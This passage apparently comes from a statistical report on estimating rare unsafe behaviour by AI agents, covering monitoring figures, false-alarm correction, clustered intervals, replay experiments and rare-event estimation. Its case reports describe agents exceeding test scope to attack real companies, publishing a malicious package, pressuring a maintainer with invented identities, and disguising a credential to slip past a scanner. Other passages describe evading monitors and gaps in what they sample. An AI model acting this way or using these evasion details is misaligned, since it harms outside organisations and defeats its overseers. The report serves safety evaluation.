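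Replaying can also hide failures that cascade from one turn to the next, because the old model wrote the earlier turns. Suppose a new model behaves like the software in the earlier example, which failed 0.1% of the time after a success and 50% of the time after a failure, for a long-run failure rate of 0.2%. If the old model misbehaved in 0.02% of turns, the new model's simulated rate is only 0.11%.

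This effect seems modest for chat. Replaying GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations instead of its own changed the rates by a factor of at most about 2.5, and early experiments with several simulated turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. Cascades could matter more for agents, which can make many tool calls before returning to the user.

OpenAI has also tried the method on 120,000 internal runs of its coding agent. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so another language model simulated the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original run, a copy of the code and records of past tool calls, a GPT-5.4 judge picked the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without them. A cascade can develop within a simulated turn, but a single label for the turn would not show how many of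 its tool calls were unsafe.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of flags. If Astra received five and Sol ten, the 95% interval for the ratio would be 0.17 to 1.46, even if all flags were independent, so Astra could be worse. If they received 200 and 400, the interval would be 0.42 to 0.59.

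OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, which would require sampling that favours risky conversations.

### Alerts per run and incidents per completion

OpenAI described its monitoring of internal coding agents in March 2026. According to the trade news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system had covered tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 runs raised a moderate-severity alert, many of them from deliberate tests by staff. No real run triggered the highest level, which is for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

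If "tens of millions" means 10 to 90 million, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 90,000 runs raised a moderate alert. Real incidents among those alerts must be rarer, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate their rate without the number of tests. The number of separate problems is also unknown, because a thousand alerts could come from a thousand employees' unrelated work or from a few automated jobs that hit the same obstacle every night.

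Anthropic instead reports incidents as a share of completions, or single responses from the model. According to its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched other agents with permission checks disabled. Anthropic gave the same limit in its July card for Claude Opus 5. Rates of 0.009% and 0.0001% would both fall under that limit, so readers cannot tell from the two cards whether such incidents became rarer.

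A rate of 0.01% matches the upper end of OpenAI's range, 1 in 10,000, but the two figures are not comparable. An agent's run can include hundreds of completions. With 100 per run, incidents in 0.01% of completions could affect anywhere from 0.01% to 1% of runs, depending on how they cluster. The numerators also differ, since OpenAI's includes alerts from tests and Anthropic's covers particular kinds of incident.

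Monitoring may also cover some kinds of traffic much more thoroughly than others. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that its main monitor read a quarter of the completions in which agents on the most common software took potentially consequential actions, but only 0.2% of other programmatic traffic that showed signs of tool use. Each incident found in the first stream therefore represents four, and each one found in the second represents 500. If reviewers found 20 incidents in the first stream and one in the second, the estimated total would be 580, and 500 of those would come from a single case. Dividing the 21 incidents found by the number of monitored completions would not give the rate for all traffic.

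Sampling completions also favours runs with many unsafe actions. If a monitor sees only a random quarter of completions, it has a 25% chance of sampling an unsafe action in a run that contains exactly one, and a 99.9% chance in a run that contains 25. It would find about 12 of the 50 affected runs in the spread result from the start of this report, and almost certainly both affected runs in the concentrated result. Affected runs would therefore seem to contain more unsafe actions on average than they do. The imbalance is smaller for Anthropic's main monitor, which also reads the history before each sampled completion.

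Some activity is not routinely monitored. Anthropic's monitoring system did not cover most evaluations, and only a retrospective review revealed that agents had attacked real websites during the company's cybersecurity tests.

### Correcting for false alarms and missed incidents

When incidents are rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is affected. The monitor catches 90% of affected runs (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99.9% of clean ones (its specificity). Among a million runs:

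- 100 are affected, and the monitor flags 90 of them
- 999,900 are clean, and the monitor flags about 1,000 of them
- 90 of the 1,090 alerts are real, or about 8%

Taking the alert rate as the incident rate would overstate the risk elevenfold. To correct it, let *p* be the true share of affected runs, *s* the sensitivity, *f* the false alarm rate (1 minus the specificity) and *a* the share of runs with an alert. Alerts come from affected and clean runs, so

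*a* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and therefore *p* = (*a* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

In the example, *a* is 0.109% and the formula recovers 1 in 10,000. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

When *p* is much smaller than *f*, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the specificity. Assuming a specificity of 99.95% instead of 99.9% would give an estimate of 6.6 in 10,000, and assuming 99.89% would give a negative estimate. Measuring the false alarm rate with a standard error of 0.002 percentage points would take about 2.5 million runs known to be clean.

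Clustered false alarms make the estimate less precise even when the analyst knows *s* and *f* exactly. In the example, the 95% interval for the number of affected runs is 100 ± 72 if alerts are independent. It widens to 100 ± 219 if the false alarms come in batches of ten, perhaps because one unusual but harmless job runs every night.

Reviewing the alerts by hand avoids most of this trouble. If review confirms a share *v* of the alerts, then *p* = *av*/*s*, which doesn't require the specificity. The review must cover all alerts or a random sample of them. Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of internal traffic in April, far more than people could read. An automated second stage discarded 95% of the flags, and staff reviewed about 50 runs a week. In a test, the second stage forwarded four of five planted runs, so the exact 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 28% to 99%. It also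 did not forward two real incidents in which the model had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs.

Later figures suggest that this stage can lose many real incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, Mowshowitz says the stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185 but lost most of the true positives in two of the tests.

Sensitivity is harder to measure than specificity because missed incidents are rare among unflagged runs. In the example, only 10 of the roughly 999,000 unflagged runs contain an incident, so a random check of 1,000 would almost certainly find nothing. Developers therefore test monitors on planted or artificial incidents. Anthropic's monitors flagged 96% of one set of simulated sabotage attempts and 72% of a set of artificial reasoning texts. They flagged only 32% of a set in which long harmless passages surrounded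 the harmful part, though Anthropic considers this set less like its real use. With 90 confirmed incidents, the estimated total would be 94, 125 or 281, depending on which set best resembles actual incidents.

SecurityBrief New Zealand also reports that OpenAI's monitor caught every interaction that employees had separately reported. If there were 20 such reports, the 95% lower bound on the monitor's sensitivity would be 86%, but only for the kind of incident that employees notice. The monitor could still miss most of the incidents they don't notice.

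### Errors that repeat

A monitor that judges every action has many chances to be wrong about a run. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% per action, 9.5% of clean 100-action runs would raise at least one alarm if the errors were independent. If the monitor instead repeated any error on every action in a run, only 0.1% of clean runs would raise an alarm, but each of them would raise 100. Counting alarms rather than flagged runs would then make one repeated error look like 100 unsafe actions.

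Asking a judge model for several verdicts on the same run has a similar weakness. The table applies the design effect to five verdicts, using the correlation between their errors as the ICC. It also shows how much a second flag helps for the monitor in the example above. The correlation applies separately to clean runs and to affected runs.

| Correlation between errors | Independent verdicts that five are worth | Chance that a run is affected after two flags |
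|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 98.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 14.6% |
| 0.93 | 1.1 | 8.8% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 8.3% |

After one flag, the chance that a run is unsafe is 8.3%. If the monitor's errors were independent, a second flag would make it very likely that the run is unsafe, because the monitor would rarely flag a clean run twice. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, a clean run that has been falsely flagged once has a 50% chance of being flagged again, so the second flag adds little evidence.

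An ICC between repeated ratings does not measure this correlation directly, because a perfect judge would also have an ICC of 1. To separate consistent accuracy from consistent error, the evaluator needs runs whose true status is known, and should calculate the correlation separately for clean and affected runs. A human reviewer or a different model is usually a better second judge than another call to the same model, if it makes different mistakes.

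A monitor can also miss the same kind of incident repeatedly. When a METR staff member tried to evade Anthropic's main monitor, the monitor's current version scored 7.5 out of 10 against ten moderately sophisticated strategies but caught almost none of the attacks that used the best one. Anthropic scored these attacks by strategy rather than by transcript, which makes sense because a hundred transcripts of one undetected strategy would reveal only one weakness.

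Misses may also become more common if an agent can learn from the monitor. A separate monitor that Anthropic used during training caught about 90% of the reward hacking examples in a test. Anthropic then took examples that the monitor reliably caught and let the model rewrite them repeatedly while reading the monitor's reasoning. About 40% of these fell below the threshold for a severe alert.

Anthropic argues that an agent inclined to cause serious harm would probably try more than once, which would give the monitor several chances to catch it. Its calculation assumes that the agent decides independently at each of *n* opportunities. The chance of exactly one attempt is then at most (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n*−1), which approaches 37% for large *n*, so the agent is more likely to make either no attempt or at least two. But with an average of one attempt, no attempt is more likely than two or more,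 and an agent that tries at all has a 58% chance of trying exactly once. With an average of 0.1, that chance is 95%. The argument is stronger if one attempt makes another more likely, but only if the monitor does not miss them all for the same reason.

### What developers should publish

By September 2026, OpenAI was monitoring all tool use in the public deployment of GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's system card for the model describes internal monitoring of complete runs, including the model's reasoning. A developer with such records could publish figures from which outsiders can calculate a clustered interval:

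- the number of runs, users, tasks or projects, and weeks, with the share of each stream of traffic that the monitor read
- the number of confirmed affected runs, without deliberate tests
- the number of affected runs for each user, task and week, as tables without names
- the number of incidents in each affected run, with the rule for grouping unsafe actions into incidents
- the share of alerts that people reviewed, the share of those that were real, and the monitor's sensitivity on planted incidents

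Totals and averages are not enough. Suppose a developer reports 250 affected runs from 60 users out of many thousands. When incidents are rare and no user accounts for much of the traffic, the clustered standard error of the total is approximately

√(*y*₁² + *y*₂² + …),

where *y* is the number of affected runs for each user. If the 60 users had about four each, the 95% interval would be 250 ± 63. If 50 users had one each, nine had ten each and one had 110, it would be 250 ± 224. Treating the runs as independent would give 250 ± 31 in both cases.

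In the uneven case, one user supplies 44% of the affected runs, so the interval is unreliable. A reader with the table could see this and recalculate the total without that user, which gives 140 ± 60. The same calculation for tasks and weeks would show which grouping matters most. A developer that considers the tables too sensitive could publish only the sum of squares for each grouping, which is enough to calculate the standard error but would not show how much depends on a single user.

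## Case reports of long runs with many unsafe actions

Case reports describe a few runs in detail, whereas monitoring figures cover many runs with little detail about each. In 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations, and Anthropic has since traced several of those runs almost action by action. Case reports show how a long unsafe run develops, but they usually don't give the total number of runs, which is needed to estimate how often one occurs.

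### Seven runs in one partner's test environments

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a target machine and retrieve hidden data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions told the agent that it had no internet access but set no limits on where it could search. A misconfiguration had left the internet open. By early September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and published a longer assessment. An outside partner, Irregular, built the environments for all four.

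The four incidents comprise seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | Affected runs | Start of the unsafe stretch | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Chose its plan by action 69 of about 1,880 | Session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | About action 770 of 1,330 | Model recognised a real company and broke off |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | About action 1,820 of 2,070 (in one run) | Model lost access to the system |
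| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | After the model failed to abort the task | Model used up its token budget |

Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with almost the same name, then downloaded and altered its user data.

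In three of the four incidents, the agent first met an obstacle. Opus 4.7 could not find the hidden data. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The Opus 4.6 version accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) warns that agents often look for other routes when a task can't be completed, and asks partners to check that every task is solvable. A statistical model with a constant hazard would not capture this change in risk partway through a run.

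Anthropic does not give the number of unsafe actions in each run, and the number would depend heavily on how they were counted. The safety classifier in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions. A second monitor flagged about 50% when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning described the environment as simulated. For 1,880 actions, those shares are about 1,240, 940 and 19 unsafe actions. Anthropic thinks the second monitor would probably have missed the incident, and then the count of affected runs would have been wrong too.

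### Six runs, three incidents or one cause

The July review found six affected runs among the 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic grouped the six runs into three incidents with one shared cause. The rate depends on whether one counts affected runs, incidents or causes.

| What counts as one event | Events | Rate per 100,000 runs | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
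| Affected run | 6 | 4.3 | 1.6 to 9.3 |
| Incident | 3 | 2.1 | 0.4 to 6.2 |
| Shared cause | 1 | 0.7 | 0.02 to 4.0 |

The interval for affected runs is too narrow because it treats the four Opus 4.7 runs as independent, even though all four repeated one task and attacked the same company. In at least one of them, the model also found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI agents left behind. The interval for incidents has a similar problem because all three incidents depended on the same misconfiguration.

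The denominator is wrong for the shared cause, because one configuration error can affect every run in a set of environments. The rate of such errors should be calculated per partner or per environment. If Anthropic had ten comparable partners and one had a faulty set-up, the rate would be 10%, with an exact interval of 0.3% to 45%. That wide range is the relevant one for a company about to hire an eleventh partner.

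The July count was also incomplete because the AI agent used to search the transcripts missed a set of runs that had internet access. Anthropic found the fourth incident, from January 2026, while assembling transcripts for METR in August.

It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, logs of subagents (helpers an agent starts for part of a job) and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again but no others as severe.

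Seven affected runs in 481 million transcripts is 1.5 per 100 million, about 2,900 times lower than the July rate. The rate fell because the larger scan mostly added transcripts in which the agent probably could not reach a real outside system, not because the models had become safer. Even at the first stage, 98% of transcripts showed no sign of internet access. Runs without outside access are like the risk-free share in a zero-inflated model. Adding them lowers the overall rate but gives no information about how an agent behaves when it can do harm. Restricting the denominator to the 9.2 million flagged transcripts does not solve this, because a web address in a transcript does not mean the agent could connect to it.

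The scan is more useful as a check for missed incidents. It found all four known incidents. If those four are typical of severe incidents, the 95% lower bound on the scan's sensitivity is 47%, so it could have missed about as many severe incidents as it found. Anthropic reports only that no other incidents were of similar or worse severity, which leaves open how many milder ones occurred.

### Runs in which the agent had the opportunity

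A more useful rate is the share of runs that go wrong among those where the agent could reach real systems. Anthropic does not report how many runs took place in the misconfigured environments. The seven affected runs would be 35% of the total if there were 20 such runs, and 0.35% if there were 2,000.

UK AISI had a similar incident in July 2026 and published the total number of runs. According to its *Incident Report*, it was testing seven models on a cybersecurity challenge and had deliberately allowed internet access in all 122 runs. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs by Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms, and one was among the 35 runs by GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had none in 44 runs between them.

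Mythos 5's rate is therefore 21%. The exact 95% interval is 10% to 36%, but this calculation requires independent runs, and these were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. An unsafe run changed the conditions of later ones, which is a cascade between runs. All the runs also attempted the same challenge, so the interval does not apply to other tasks.

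UK AISI listed 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and stressed that they "were not separate incidents". Most came from one sustained effort to get malicious code into an open-source project, in which the agent invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer.

To get more data, Anthropic built a simulated replication in which the only solution was outside the permitted scope, so every run gave the model an opportunity to exceed it. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

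Anthropic presents this as an improvement, and it is one compared with Mythos 5. But Opus 4.7, an older model responsible for four of the seven real runs, had a rate of only 22%, and Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest at 12%. These results suggest one unusually bad model more than a steady decline.

If each model had 150 independent runs, the margins of error would be about 5 to 8 percentage points. If the runs instead came from ten scenarios with 15 runs each and an ICC of 0.3, the design effect would be 5.2, and the margin for Mythos 5 would grow from 6 to 14 points. The gap between Mythos 5 and its successors would still be clear, but the difference between Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5.1 would not.

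The absolute rates are harder to interpret because an automated auditor was trying to elicit harmful actions, and Anthropic does not know how often similar conditions arise in deployment. In every harmful run, the model also stated that the environment or the people in it were fake, which was true. Mythos 5's rate of 82% in these runs is about four times its rate in the AISI runs, although both sets gave it an opportunity to act unsafely. How often an agent takes such an opportunity evidently depends on other conditions, such as whether it can see a legitimate solution.

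Six of the 141,006 runs were affected, a rate of about 4 per 100,000. If agents acted unsafely in 82% of runs with an opportunity to do so, about seven such runs would be enough to produce six affected runs. If they did so in 21%, it would take about 29. Either number of runs could easily go unnoticed among 141,006, so the low overall rate offers little reassurance about a run in which the opportunity arises.

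Anthropic argues that cybersecurity tests are unusually likely to produce this behaviour, because they favour persistence and because evaluators run them many thousands of times. Only the persistence raises the rate per run, since running more tests produces more incidents at the same rate.

### Restarting the models partway through

To find out why the models kept going, Anthropic cut the transcripts off at chosen points, sometimes edited them, and let the models continue. When a replay lasted more than one turn, another Claude model simulated the tool results. The replays resemble the experiments with planted histories, except that their histories came from real runs.

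In one test, the researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came last, and in 55%, 45% and 40% when one, two or three of its own turns followed the reminder, respectively. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7.

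Momentum is a plausible explanation, but an instruction might also have less effect the further back it is, whatever the turns in between contain. Replays with harmless turns after the reminder would help distinguish these explanations. All the percentages are multiples of five, which is consistent with 20 replays per condition. If that was the number, the exact intervals are 68% to 99% when the reminder comes last and 19% to 64% when it is three turns back, so the overall decline is clear but the order of the last three values is uncertain.

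More replays would make these figures more precise only for this run. Anthropic similarly notes that when it asks the model follow-up questions, extra samples from the same actions add little because the samples are highly correlated.

Evidence that the internet was real affected Mythos 5's statements more than its actions. When such evidence appeared just before the model committed to its plan, the model said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but still went ahead in about 45%. An explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, although in 22% of replays the model then looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

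The internal research model had stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. In July, Anthropic cited this as a possible sign that more advanced models respond more appropriately. But when the researchers replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays. The original outcome may therefore have been lucky, which nobody could have known from that run alone.

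Anthropic notes that the long-term risk depends on whether successive decisions to continue are independent. If each stretch of ten actions carried a separate 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would still be running after 100 actions in 57% of cases and after 500 in 6%. If the tendency to stop or continue were fixed for the whole run, 94.5% of runs would continue until something else ended them. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. The chance of stopping also depended on what the model saw. It fell to zero when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and rose to 100% when they inserted into the model's reasoning a statement that the environment was real.

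Some interventions worked well. When the instructions offered a way to abandon a broken task without penalty, the research model took it in every replay within four turns after it discovered that its target was down. When replays started later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it took the offer within ten turns in only 40% of them. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in 69% of unmodified replays, in 23% when the company's system displayed a notice that access was not permitted, and in none when the operator prohibited access.

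AISI ran its own replays starting from the attempted attack on the open-source project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replaced the history with a summary and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even though it usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added an instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays (12%, exact interval 3% to 31%).

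These experiments are strong evidence that an agent that has acted unsafely in a run tends to keep doing so, but much weaker evidence that one unsafe action causes the next, because none of them removes the earlier unsafe actions and leaves everything else unchanged. In replays from a point before Mythos 5 had done anything harmful, it acted outside its sandbox (the closed test environment) 74% to 89% of the time, so the situation alone was apparently enough to create a high risk.

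In replays starting from the point at which Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 declined to take the next step about 23% of the time, while other models declined 53% to 100% of the time. Part of this gap may come from selection, since the replays started at a point where Mythos 5 was already known to have gone ahead.

### Run length and whole-run judgement at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that the company paused after failures that its existing tests had not detected. The model, which had disproved the unit distance conjecture in geometry, was built to work autonomously for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. During one test, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its results on a public website, although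 its instructions were to post them only to an internal channel.

Even at a constant hazard of 5% per hour, 40% of 10-hour runs would include an unsafe action, compared with 83% of 34-hour runs. The hazard may also rise during a run. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, but its account does not break incidents down by run length, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of longer exposure from that of a rising hazard. Separating them using Anthropic's seven runs would also require the lengths of comparable runs that had no unsafe actions.

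OpenAI also concluded that judging each action separately was no longer enough. In one case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to retrieve other systems' private solutions, and the model disguised a credential so that the scanner would not recognise it. Each step in such a sequence can look acceptable by itself, so an evaluator who labels single actions might record no unsafe actions in a run that someone reading the whole run would record as affected. In such cases, the per-action rate and the ICC between actions are the wrong measures, and the run is the better unit.

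Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. When the company replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the ones they missed were low in severity. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed, but it doesn't give the number of runs, so this result can't be used to calculate an upper bound on the rate.

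### How incidents enter the record

METR collects reports of this kind. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, in a version from mid-2026, lists 44 cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. They come from:

- METR's own capability tests (18 cases), from which it chose the most interesting after a quick review
- public documents (24 cases), which an AI agent searched for incidents described in enough detail
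- companies that shared cases anonymously (2 cases)

METR had found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests, so the 18 are a small selection, chosen because they were unusual. Of the public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that publishes detailed accounts will contribute more cases than one that publishes little, so this difference does not suggest that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

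METR grades each case on how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it deceived, and 25 of the 44 cases involve both. No agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This holds for the listed cases, but an agent that erased evidence would be less likely to be listed. METR also warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

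The timing of reports can mislead in the same way. Anthropic began its July review two days after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models, and identified three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything. Several reports in one summer may therefore result more from increased searching than from an increase in incidents.

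Case reports are better evidence on questions that do not depend on the total number of runs. One confirmed case is enough to show that a kind of harm is possible, and a detailed transcript lets researchers test explanations by restarting the run. Reports can also reveal shared causes, such as Irregular's misconfiguration, that a table of affected runs would not show. The first explanation may still change after further study. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, but its later assessment found both biased reasoning and recklessness in the models.

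METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. Järviniemi and colleagues report that AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR does not appear to have published either investigation by early December 2026. In October it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied only on Anthropic's August risk report. For estimating rates, the full investigation would be most useful if it reported the number of runs in Irregular's misconfigured environments, including those in which the agent met an obstacle and stopped.

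## Estimating rates too low to observe directly

Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review were affected. At that rate, an evaluator with 1,000 runs would have a 96% chance of seeing no affected runs. Showing directly that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without an incident. Several recent methods are meant to estimate such rates from far fewer runs, but most need the model's weights or token probabilities, which evaluators outside the developer often lack.

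### Weighting runs from a less safe model

In importance sampling, the evaluator runs an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then corrects for the alteration. Each run with an incident gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimated rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs. A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so an evaluator with access to both models can calculate the weights exactly.

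Suppose the original model acts unsafely in 1 run in 10,000 and the altered model does so in 20% of runs, with every kind of unsafe run 2,000 times as likely. Each unsafe run from the altered model then has a weight of 1/2,000. A sample of 1,000 altered runs contains about 200 unsafe ones, so the estimate is (200 × 1/2,000)/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Its standard error is about 6% of the rate. Sampling the original model directly would need 2.5 million runs for the same precision.

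Now suppose the altered model amplifies one kind of failure far more than another.

| Unsafe act | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuses a key | 2 in 100,000 runs | 20% of runs | 0.0001 |
| Deletes a log | 8 in 100,000 runs | 1 in 10,000 runs | 0.8 |

The true total is still 1 in 10,000, but about 90% of the time, 1,000 altered runs include no log deletion. The estimate is then about 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true rate, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.8 to 2.2 in 100,000. In most of the other cases, a single log deletion adds 80 in 100,000, making the estimate about eight times the true rate. The method is right on average, but its true standard error is 2.5 times the rate. This is hardly better than running the original model 1,000 times, which gives a standard error of 3.2 times the rate.

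Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate these two sources of error. For *N* runs,

variance relative to the squared rate = [(1 − *r*)/*r* + *D*/*r*]/*N*,

where *r* is the share of altered runs that are affected, and *D* measures how unevenly the alteration amplifies different affected runs. *D* is 0 in the even example and about 1,280 in the uneven one. The evaluator cannot measure *D* from a sample without log deletions, because all the observed weights are equal and look perfectly stable.

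### How well reweighting has worked

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made five open-weight models less safe by steering them, or adding a vector associated with harmful answers to their internal activations. They tested the models on 313 harmful requests. Estimates from 1,000 steered responses per request generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000. Across this and other tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting.

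The comparison provides little evidence about the rarest failures because it excluded every request for which the 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful response. For Phi-4, one of the five models, that was 73% of requests. The direct counts still show that checking a single response per request can miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests when it always chose its most likely next token, but 74% of requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random samples.

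Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events. They trained the altered model to produce the event, with a penalty for departing too far from the original. They used mostly simple events, such as a particular word appearing when GPT-2 continues "Once upon a time", so that they could calculate the true probability accurately from the model's token probabilities. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method used on average over 800 times less computation than direct sampling, even counting training. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million typically came within a factor of about 15 of the true probability.

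The method saved fewer samples when an event could happen in more ways. For events with a probability of a few in a million, direct sampling needed over 1,000 times as many samples as the method when three words had to appear in a fixed order, but only about 200 times as many when any order counted. An agent can usually do the same harm in many ways, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

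In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) make unusual outputs more common without training an altered model, by repeatedly rewriting the end of an output and accepting or rejecting each change. They tested this on the readability of children's stories from a very small model. When Yang and colleagues applied the method to their word events, it found none with a probability below about 1 in 100,000.

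### Extrapolating from models that fail more often

Evaluators can also measure how the failure rate changes between a less safe model and a safe one, then extend the trend to estimate the safe model's rate. In logit-path extrapolation, the evaluator blends the two models' token predictions in different proportions. The logarithm of the failure rate often falls in a nearly straight line as the blend approaches the safe model, so a few blends that fail often can be enough to fit the line.

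On Qwen 3 4B, with a version stripped of its refusals as the less safe model, this method needed up to 30 times fewer runs than direct sampling to separate prompts the model complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from prompts it never complied with. A method can classify prompts well and still estimate their compliance rates inaccurately.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested the rates directly. Their method compares a model before and after safety training and pushes its token predictions in the opposite direction from the change. A number α sets how far. The safety-trained model is at −1, the earlier model is at 0, and positive values are less safe than either. An unlabelled scan picks one value, α*, at which failures are common but the trend still looks straight. The evaluator then checks about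 1,000 outputs there and calculates

rate at α = rate at α* × e^(−*s*(α* − α)).

The slope *s* comes from how the probability of each observed failure changes with α, so no second measurement is needed.

In one example, Qwen3-8B had to compare two secret tokens without leaking information through timing. At α* = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 outputs (12%) failed. The safety-trained model is 5.5 units away. If the slope *s* were 1.5, its estimated failure rate would be 12% × e^(−8.25), or about 3 in 100,000. At this distance, a slope 10% lower would more than double the estimate.

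In this example, estimates from an early version with four measured points were within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts. In the full evaluation, 37 of 41 estimates from the final method were within a factor of three, for rates as low as a few in 100,000.

Reichherzer and colleagues also reweighted the same outputs by importance sampling, and some results closely resemble the missed log deletions above. On one programming task, direct sampling found 21 failures, a rate of 1.2 in 10,000. None of those failing programs appeared in the amplified sample, and the reweighted estimate was 1.3% of the direct count, with an interval of 0.8% to 2.0%. In a separate experiment, a single output supplied 99.1% of one estimate. That output was absent from a batch drawn with slightly more amplification, whose estimate was 283 times too low.

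Extrapolation did better on the first of these tasks, with an estimate 1.3 times the direct count, but it can still miss failures. In the table above, a trend fitted to key misuse would describe only key misuse. On another task, the extrapolated rate was 0.86 times the direct count, even though none of the five failing programs in that count had appeared in the amplified sample. All five used the safe file loader and failed the test for mishandling an error, so they did not demonstrate the vulnerability that the training was meant to remove. The close match between the two rates may be partly luck, since the estimate at the next training checkpoint was only 0.12 times the direct count.

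### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

The methods so far estimate the risk of one prompt at a time, but risk varies enormously between prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each harmful request 25 times without changing its meaning. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewrite.

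Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such differences to predict risk at a larger scale. They estimate the probability *p* of an unsafe response for each query in a small sample, keep the ten highest values, and convert each to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They extend this line to estimate the risk of the worst query in a larger set.

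Suppose that among 900 queries, the riskiest has a *p* of 10^−3 and the tenth riskiest has a *p* of 10^−4. Going from the top 1 in 90 to the top 1 in 900 has multiplied the exponent by 0.75. The line repeats this for every further tenfold increase:

- worst of 9,000 queries: 10^−2.25, or 0.6%
- worst of 90,000 queries: 10^−1.69, or 2%

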